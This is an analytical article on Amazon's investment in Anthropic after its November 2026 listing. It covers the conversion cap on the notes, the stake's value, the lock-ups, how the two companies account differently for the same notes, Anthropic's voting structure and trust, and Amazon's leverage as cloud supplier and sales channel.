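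Amazon can make room under the cap much faster by selling shares. If it sold 500 million shares to outside investors, it could convert roughly 570 million from the notes at the next quarter end. The cap therefore limits how much stock Amazon can hold at one time much more than it limits how much Amazon can eventually get from the notes.

Amazon can also lift the cap. Anthropic wrote in the final prospectus that "Amazon has elected not to waive" it, which implies that the choice is Amazon's. Because Amazon can remove the cap, it seems to protect Amazon more than it protects Anthropic.

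Amazon's reasons for wanting such protection are less clear, but one may be accounting. Under US rules, an investor with significant influence over a company normally records its share of that company's profits and losses, and the usual threshold for such influence is 20% of the voting stock. Amazon's stock carries no ordinary vote, so the threshold may not matter much here, but staying well below it avoids a dispute over whether it applies. A smaller stake may also attract less attention from competition regulators.

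Amazon gives up little by waiting to convert its notes. They gain value along with the shares, and they rank ahead of stock if Anthropic fails. While it waits, Amazon forgoes any dividend on the shares and the freedom to sell them quickly.

### The listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on the evening of 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had told investors the day before to expect. It sold 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion.

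Trading began the next day at $111.50, and the stock closed near $97. It closed at $88.30 on the second day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) described a wider sell-off in AI stocks that day. The following week the price fell as low as $73.85, well below what buyers in the offering had paid.

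The stock recovered just as fast, rising about 16% on 30 November alone to $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December it touched $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within minutes of the opening, according to a short market report, TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. The report puts the drop at 5.45%, so the previous day's close must have been about $121.

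### What the stake is worth

The table multiplies Amazon's holdings by the share price at each point. The last column assumes that every remaining note converts.

| When | Price | Stock only | Stock and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering, 18 November | $83 | $160.7 billion | $289.2 billion |
| First close, 19 November | about $97 | $188 billion | $338 billion |
| Close on 20 November | $88.30 | $171.0 billion | $307.6 billion |
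| Low of the following week | $73.85 | $143.0 billion | $257.3 billion |
| Close on 30 November | $106.45 | $206.1 billion | $370.9 billion |
| Morning of 4 December | $114.44 | $221.6 billion | $398.7 billion |

Between the low and the morning of 4 December, the value of Amazon's entire holding in Anthropic rose by about $141 billion, nearly eight times what Amazon has invested. Any figure for the stake's value goes out of date within days.

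Two values circulated on the day of the listing, $159 billion from Liverance and $161 billion from Lichtenberg. Both use the $83 price, but Liverance counted the 1.92 billion shares in the amended prospectus, while Lichtenberg counted the 1.94 billion in the final one.

Both writers also compared the value of the stock with all $18 billion that Amazon has invested. That understates Amazon's gain, because part of the $18 billion paid for notes that are still outstanding. If the remaining notes convert at the average price of $3.37, they cost Amazon about $5.2 billion and the stock cost about $12.8 billion. Lichtenberg values the notes separately, at roughly $128 billion. Including the notes, Amazon's gain before tax was about $271 billion at the offering price and $381 billion on 4 December.

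Leaving out the notes also understates what the investment is worth to Amazon's shareholders. Liverance calculates that the stake is worth about $15 for each Amazon share, or 5.5% of Amazon's market value. Adding the notes raises this to about $27 a share, or 10%. A $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of the stake by $1.9 billion, and of the stake and notes together by about $3.5 billion.

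Amazon's 14.6% is a share of Anthropic's 13.22 billion outstanding shares, which were worth about $1.10 trillion at the offering price of $83. Anthropic's headline valuation of $1.5 trillion at that price is based on the 18.14 billion shares that could exist. Multiplying 14.6% by the headline valuation gives $219 billion, which is about $58 billion too high.

Amazon couldn't turn its holding into cash at these prices. It owns more shares than Anthropic sold in the public offering, and more than twice as many as were traded on a very busy first day. A large sale would push the price down, and Amazon would owe tax on the profit.

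### When can Amazon sell?

Amazon can't sell most of its holding yet, and may not be free to sell all of it until late 2027. It has said it is keeping its shares, so the restrictions may not affect it for a while.

A lock-up is an agreement by existing shareholders not to sell for a set time after a listing, so that the market isn't flooded with stock. Anthropic's lock-ups end in stages. MarketWatch lists the main releases:

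- 15 December 2026: up to 303 million Class A and Class N shares
- 5 January 2027: another 303 million
- 19 January and 2 February 2027: 353 million each time
- the second full trading day after Anthropic reports its 2026 results: 1.7 billion

Further releases follow each set of results, roughly every two weeks, until everything is free about a year after the listing.

These numbers are totals for all holders, and no date has been published for Amazon alone. The restrictions seem to cover Amazon because they apply to about 15.5 billion shares, including those that convertible notes could become, and Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding at the end of September. The suppliers that bought shares in the private placement have no lock-up on those shares, but Amazon wasn't one of them.

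Amazon has about 22% of the locked-up shares, counting its notes. If Anthropic releases the same proportion of everyone's holding each time, Amazon could sell about 68 million shares on 15 December, worth $7.8 billion at $114.44 each. The actual schedule may well favor employees over large partners, which would make Amazon's first release smaller or later.

### Why Amazon recorded two prices for the same company

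At the end of September, Amazon recorded its Anthropic notes at about $79.44 a share and its Anthropic preferred stock at about $56.40, although both convert into the same Class N stock. The values differed by roughly 40% because Amazon followed a different accounting rule for each, not because it thought one was worth that much more than the other.

Amazon revalues the notes every quarter at fair value, an estimate of what a buyer would pay on that day. The estimate can reflect expected events, and Amazon includes "anticipated securities offerings" among its inputs. By September, Anthropic was widely expected to list at a much higher price than in May.

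Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic has no market price because the company is private, so Amazon bases its value on the price in the latest deal it has observed and changes it only when there is a new deal. The latest was the Series H round of May and June, at $58.90 a share after the split. Amazon's value of $56.40 a share is slightly lower, perhaps because its older shares have different terms. There was no new round over the summer, and the value barely moved.

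| End of | Notes | Preferred stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $42.2 billion | $32.0 billion | $74.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $97.9 billion | $92.5 billion | $190.4 billion |
| September 2026 | $146.2 billion | $92.5 billion | $238.7 billion |

*Amazon’s Anthropic Stake Skyrockets As the AI Startup Heads for an IPO* (2026) gives the March value of the notes, taken from Amazon's quarterly report. These figures are carrying values, the amounts at which Amazon records the holdings in its accounts. By September the total was more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend on Amazon's cloud. It was still well below the holdings' market value after the listing, mainly because the preferred stock was still recorded at a price from the spring.

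### Amazon's gains in 2026

The two holdings also affect Amazon's profit differently. Amazon records a gain on the preferred stock in net income right away, while a gain on the notes first goes into other comprehensive income, a separate part of the accounts for gains and losses that a company hasn't yet realized, and reaches net income only later, for example when the notes convert.

| Quarter of 2026 | Gain in Amazon's profit, before tax | Main reason |
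|---|---|---|
| First | $16.8 billion | Series G round, and notes that converted |
| Second | $53.4 billion | Series H round |
| Third | about $0.04 billion | no new funding round |

AllMind found a $50.5 billion markup on the preferred stock in Amazon's second-quarter report. That markup and $10 billion of new stock account for the whole rise in the stock's balance-sheet value, from $32.0 billion in March to $92.5 billion in June. The remaining $2.9 billion of the second-quarter gain must have come from something else.

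Lichtenberg reports a lower total gain of $62.9 billion for the first nine months on all of Amazon's private investments, mostly Anthropic. The three quarterly markups on Anthropic's preferred stock ($12.3 billion, $50.5 billion and $39 million) add up to $62.8 billion, so Lichtenberg's figure most likely leaves out the gain on converting notes.

The third quarter was one of the best for Amazon's investment in Anthropic, but Amazon's profit didn't reflect it. The notes rose by $48.3 billion, more than twice Amazon's net income for the quarter, and none of the increase counted as profit. Net income fell from $21.19 billion to $20.69 billion. Xinhua reports that Amazon attributed the fall to the comparison with a year earlier, when it had a $9.5 billion gain from Anthropic.

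Amazon's fourth-quarter results will probably look very different, because it can now value its Anthropic stock at the market price and the listing should add several months of gains to profit at once. If Anthropic's shares end the year at $114.44, the former preferred stock will add about $96 billion to Amazon's profit before tax. The notes that converted at the listing could add more than $30 billion. For comparison, Amazon earned $28.1 billion from its operations in the whole third quarter.

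After that, Amazon's profit will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. With Amazon's stake at its present size, every $10 change in the share price over a quarter would raise or lower that quarter's profit by about $19 billion.

### Why did Anthropic record a loss on the same notes?

Amazon's gain on what Anthropic owes it is a loss for Anthropic. Suppose a company borrows $100 million on a note that converts into 10 million shares. If the share price rises from $10 to $50, the value of the stock it owes rises from $100 million to $500 million, and the company records the extra $400 million as a loss.

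Anthropic recorded $94.3 billion of these losses in the first nine months of 2026, nearly three times its revenue, and attributed them to "increases in our enterprise valuation". No cash left the company, but Anthropic's other shareholders bear a real cost, because Amazon will get stock at about $3.37 a share, while new investors paid $83 a share.

A rise in the notes' value hurts Anthropic's reported results more than it helps Amazon's, because Anthropic has to include the loss in its results each quarter, while Amazon keeps the matching gain out of its net income until the notes convert.

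The two companies also recorded different amounts for the notes. At the end of September, Anthropic recorded them at $130.5 billion, or about $70.91 a share, which was $15.7 billion less than Amazon's figure for the same day.

Neither company has explained the difference. Cape Fear Advisors expects some gap, since a company valuing its own debt has to allow for the chance that it won't pay. That risk can't explain much of this gap, because nearly all the value of the notes is in the shares, and a company can issue shares even when it is short of cash. Even treating the entire $6.2 billion of principal as worthless would explain less than half of the gap.

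More likely, the companies made different guesses about the listing, since in September they had to estimate its price, its date and the chance that it wouldn't happen. Anthropic valued each share near the bottom of the $70 to $78 range it later offered to investors, while Amazon's valuation was just above the top. Anthropic may also have applied a larger discount for the time before anyone could sell the stock.

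Amazon's estimate was closer at the $83 offering price, which made the notes worth about $152.8 billion, $6.6 billion more than Amazon's figure and $22.3 billion more than Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure was briefly closer when the stock hit its low a week later. The price moved so far in both directions within three weeks that neither comparison is much evidence of who valued the notes more carefully in September.

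The gap should be much smaller in the next accounts, because both companies can now start from the same market price. Anthropic may still report large losses. If the shares end the year at $114.44, the remaining notes will add roughly another $67 billion to its losses in the fourth quarter. Because most of the notes remain above the cap, Anthropic's results will keep swinging like this until the notes convert or fall due.

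## What say does Amazon have in how Anthropic is run?

Amazon has almost no formal say in how Anthropic is run. Its Class N stock carries no vote on directors or mergers, and Amazon holds no board seat. It does have leverage over Anthropic's commercial decisions, because it rents computing capacity to Anthropic and sells Claude to its own cloud customers.

### The five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only two of them carry a claim on the company's value. Anthropic describes all five on the cover of its amended prospectus of 17 November 2026.

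| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), one share | Elects a majority of the board | None |
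| F | The co-founders' company, one share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company whose members are the seven co-founders. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new share issues can't dilute its 50.1%. Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

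The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.7 billion together. Subtracting the known Class N holdings from Anthropic's total leaves at most about 8.6 billion Class A shares, so the founders' 1.7 billion add roughly 10 percentage points to their voting power, bringing it to about 60%. Rijo also found among the exhibits two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

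Under Nasdaq's rules, a company like this is a "controlled company" because one holder has more than half the votes for directors. It can skip some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors.

The LTBT's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Four of the five positions are filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
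- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote, so Amazon has no part in selecting them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors.

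Two arrangements that affect how Anthropic is run don't involve Amazon. Class E stock gives employees a vote on specified protections, and Rijo reports that a holder who joins a competitor loses the stock. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but he expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### Who elects a director?

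Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the general stockholder vote fills three and the trust fills four, one of which requires additional approval.

The founders' company could defeat an Amazon-backed candidate for any of the three seats by 50.1% to 49.9%, even if every Class A stockholder supported that candidate. For the other four seats, Amazon would have to persuade the trustees.

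Amazon would gain little if its stock carried votes. If its holding were Class A shares, it would make up about 18% of that class and carry about 9% of the general vote. But Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A stockholders' votes will generally not change the result, so Amazon is not much worse off than the public stockholders who can vote.

Class A stockholders would vote to fill the three seats if the founders were deadlocked or their special share had expired. Amazon still couldn't take part, because Class N stock generally becomes Class A only when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold 500 million shares to pension funds, for example, the funds would get the 500 million votes.

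Amazon had no ordinary vote before the listing either. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) described the board as it stood in early October. Common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had the other four seats, one of which was vacant. Amazon's preferred stock was nonvoting, so Amazon couldn't vote in Razavi's election.

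At the listing, the preferred stockholders' seat became one of the three seats filled by the general vote. The founders can now decide who gets it, so outside investors as a group lost a seat. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the founders' voting control. Amazon's stock probably gave it no ordinary vote on that change.

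### Who would decide a merger?

Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs approval from the board and then from stockholders with a majority of the votes. Directors chosen by the trust would be the majority on Anthropic's board. The founders' company could approve or block the merger by itself in the stockholder vote, unless the charter requires something more, such as a Class E vote.

According to loops, the charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, including the transfer of a majority of the shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to oppose a deal.

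Amazon would have no vote at either stage. It should get the same price per share as Class A holders, because the two classes differ only in voting and conversion. In some mergers, Delaware law also lets stockholders, including those without a vote, reject the price and ask a court to set a fair one.

The same rules prevent a hostile takeover by Amazon. Even if Amazon bought every Class A share on the market, the founders could block a merger.

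### When the law gives Amazon a vote

Class N stock has no vote "except as otherwise required by law". In Delaware, the main exception is that a class votes separately on an amendment to the company's charter that would make that class's rights worse.

For example, Anthropic might propose that Class N stock receive only half the dividend paid on Class A. A majority of the Class N votes would have to approve the change, and Amazon has between 40% and 50% of them. That range allows for the possibility that Microsoft's and Nvidia's earlier purchases also became Class N stock. It excludes the shares in Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which probably can't vote. Amazon and Google together could almost certainly block the change.

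This protects Amazon's investment but doesn't help it direct the business. Amazon couldn't use a class vote to stop Anthropic from releasing a model or signing another cloud contract.

Stockholders also have some legal rights besides voting. They can ask to inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose. Delaware lets stockholders with a large enough stake in a public benefit corporation sue if its directors neglect their duty to balance profit with other interests. For a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, so Amazon easily qualifies.

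The trust agreement may also give Amazon a right to help enforce it. Anthropic has said that groups of stockholders can enforce the agreement if they have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. Amazon's stock might count, since that description refers to equity rather than votes. Enforcement would make the trustees follow the agreement's terms, but it wouldn't let Amazon choose directors in their place.

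### What did Amazon get by contract?

Large investors in a private company usually sign an investors' rights agreement, which sets out their rights other than voting. Anthropic's agreement was not yet public in early October, when loops speculated that it gave the preferred stockholders' director some powers. Anthropic filed it later that month as an exhibit to its prospectus.

Amazon is probably a party to the investors' rights agreement because it held so much preferred stock. Its individual rights are less clear, since press accounts of the exhibits focus on prices and funding conditions. Except for the board seat and the option to buy new shares, the last column of the table gives the usual practice when a company goes public.

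| Right | What it allows | Amazon's position | After the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Choosing a director | None | Still none |
| Board observer | Attending meetings without a vote | Unconfirmed | Usually ends |
| Information | Seeing unpublished accounts and budgets | Unconfirmed, but likely | Usually ends |
| Consent | Blocking certain decisions | Unconfirmed | Investors' vetoes usually end, lenders' may not |
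| Buying new shares | Joining later funding rounds | An option on up to $5 billion | Used up before the listing |
| First refusal | Buying shares that another holder wants to sell | Unconfirmed | Usually ends |
| Registration | Making the company register shares for public sale | Unconfirmed, but likely | Usually continues |

The most certain point is that Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board. Other groups elect all seven directors, and Amazon said in 2024 that it wouldn't have a seat.

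Amazon very likely had some private information about Anthropic before the listing, because it had to estimate the value of its notes every quarter. It could have based those estimates partly on funding rounds and press reports, so they don't prove that it had a contractual right to Anthropic's accounts. Private access to the accounts would be worth less now that Anthropic is listed and publishes them.

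Consent rights would matter most, because an investor that can veto new debt or a sale of the company has power even without a vote. Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter had a similar provision, which required approval from either 61% of its directors or the preferred stockholders' director for matters listed in an unpublished agreement, according to loops. Amazon couldn't vote for that director, so it couldn't use the veto.

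If Amazon still has a veto over anything, it more likely comes from its notes. Lenders often require borrowers to get permission before taking on certain debts or selling major assets, and most of Amazon's old notes are still outstanding. No such condition has been reported for these notes.

Registration rights are less important but should last longer. Amazon would need them mainly to sell a very large block of stock through banks, since US rules allow smaller sales without registration once the holder has owned the stock long enough.

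The redactions probably don't hide a right for Amazon to direct Anthropic. The withheld items Rijo names are all numbers, such as prices and revenue targets. That list is incomplete, but a right to veto major decisions would be hard to justify redacting, because the rule covers only information that isn't material to investors.

### Investor, supplier, sales channel and competitor

Amazon has more influence over Anthropic through their other dealings than through its stock. It supplies chips and data centers under the ten-year AWS contract, sells Claude through Bedrock (its service for using AI models), and offers its own Nova models to the same customers.

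Cloud marketplaces have become one of Anthropic's main sales channels. EconoTimes gives their share of revenue for most of the periods below, and reported the figure for the first half of 2026 in October.

| Period | Share of Anthropic's revenue from cloud marketplaces |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | 48% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 44% |

The drop in the last row implies a share of only about 40% in the third quarter. Marketplace sales for the nine months were about $14.6 billion. All these figures combine Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they overstate Anthropic's dependence on any one of them.

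A business that already rents servers from AWS can add Claude to the same account. Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest on to Anthropic. According to Rijo, Anthropic still has a direct contract with the customer, which should make it easier to keep the customer if Amazon's terms get worse. Switching to another way of buying Claude can still be a nuisance for a large company that has approved AWS as a supplier and budgeted for it.

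Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to its channel partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, when marketplace revenue was about $7.8 billion. Total fees were therefore at least $2.7 billion. That is at least a third of what customers paid if Anthropic records revenue before deducting the fees, or at least a quarter if it records revenue afterwards. Both estimates assume that all the fees were for marketplace sales.

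Amazon therefore has a good reason to sell Claude, even though Claude competes with Nova. It can also put pressure on Anthropic, for example by asking for a higher fee or giving Nova a better position in Bedrock.

In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate" and names three more specific risks:

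- The cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of other customers, ahead of Anthropic's.
- They can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms.
- They may learn things about its operations that help them compete with it.

In a prospectus, companies list almost anything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that Amazon has done any of this. But parts of it fit Amazon closely. Anthropic says the other customers include "competitors in which they have invested", and Amazon has invested in OpenAI and is one of its chip suppliers. If Amazon can't build data centers fast enough for both companies, it will have to choose which one to supply first.

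Amazon can also learn a lot about Anthropic without any right to see its accounts. Anthropic's chip orders show how fast it expects to grow, and sales through Bedrock show which businesses are buying Claude. It is less clear whether Amazon has special access to the models. In late 2024, *AI Power Couple Recommits*, an article on Amazon's second $4 billion investment, raised the possibility that it does, including for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers.

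Amazon's lack of votes also makes its dealings with Anthropic harder to see. A prospectus has sections on a company's principal stockholders and its transactions with related parties. Cape Fear Advisors point out that both sections depend on who holds voting stock, so Amazon doesn't appear in them despite being one of Anthropic's largest owners. Anthropic discusses Amazon elsewhere in the prospectus, but readers have to piece the relationship together themselves.

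### How regulators judged the earlier partnership

Regulators in Britain and the United States examined the partnership before the April 2026 deal. They did not find that Amazon controlled Anthropic or had broken the law, but neither country's regulators fully cleared the relationship.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided on 27 September 2024 that it couldn't investigate the partnership further under its merger rules, because Anthropic's UK revenue was not above £70 million and the companies' combined share of the relevant UK markets was below the required 25%. The CMA therefore didn't have to decide whether Amazon had "material influence" over Anthropic. In UK law, material influence is a weaker form of power than control, and it can come from commercial ties as well as from owning shares.

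The decision is a poor guide to how the CMA would treat the relationship today. The UK raised the revenue threshold to £100 million in 2025, but Anthropic has very likely passed it, since that is less than 3% of the nearly $4.6 billion the company earned worldwide that year. The CMA would then have to consider Amazon's influence, and Amazon's lack of votes wouldn't settle the matter.

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission began studying Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. Its staff reported on 17 January 2025 that the cloud companies had gained significant equity in the AI developers, along with some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to receive exclusive treatment. The developers also had to spend some of the investment money on the cloud companies' services.

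The staff were concerned that such partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing capacity and skilled engineers, raise the cost of switching suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information that rivals lack. The report was a study, not an enforcement case, and it covered three partnerships, so a right it describes may not be one that Amazon had.

Lina Khan, who led the FTC when the study began, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators worried about. She no longer runs the agency, so this isn't its official view.

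### Does Amazon need votes to have influence?

Anthropic's choice of suppliers is part of the case that it is independent of Amazon. Amazon was its largest outside backer for years, but Anthropic has committed at least about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, more than its minimum with AWS. It also sells Claude on all three large cloud platforms. An investor with real control would probably have kept more of that business for itself, although Amazon may have welcomed the other deals because they helped Anthropic grow when AWS was short of chips.

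Anthropic told investors that it manages chips from several suppliers as "a single, fungible pool", which means it can move work from one kind of chip to another. That weakens any threat Amazon might make. But moving work requires spare capacity elsewhere, and Anthropic was still short of capacity in the autumn.

Critics are right that Amazon has power over Anthropic as a supplier, even though its stock is nonvoting. If Amazon delayed one data center by six months, Anthropic might have to limit what its customers can use or postpone training a model. That could do much more harm than voting 9% of the shares against a director.

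Using that power would cost Amazon cloud revenue, and its Anthropic stake would probably lose far more value than Nova could earn in the meantime. Amazon is more likely to use its position to bargain for smaller things, such as greater use of Trainium or a better fee on Bedrock. Anthropic might accept those without a threat, because it also benefits from the partnership.

Zinner similarly writes that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. There is no public example of Amazon doing so, but this is only weak evidence that it has held back, since the two companies would negotiate in private.

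Amazon's influence depends more on the type of decision than on the overall balance of power. If Anthropic wanted to hold back a model for safety reasons, Amazon might lose some Bedrock fees but would still be owed the AWS minimum. It would have no vote on the delay and only a modest reason to fight it. Anthropic's own managers would feel more pressure, because they would have to pay for the capacity while the model earned nothing, so the contract can affect Anthropic's decisions even if nobody at Amazon tries to.

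Amazon has much more influence over where Anthropic runs its models. If Anthropic moved most of its work to Google's chips in 2027, it would still owe Amazon the minimum. It might also lose access to further money from the facility if the move reduced the capacity Amazon delivered.

Anthropic's share structure protects it well against Amazon choosing its leaders or forcing a sale, but helps little in negotiations over chips and fees, where the supply of computing capacity matters more. Amazon will keep much of its leverage for as long as capacity is short, even if it sells its shares. If capacity becomes plentiful, Anthropic can bargain harder with Amazon or send new work elsewhere.
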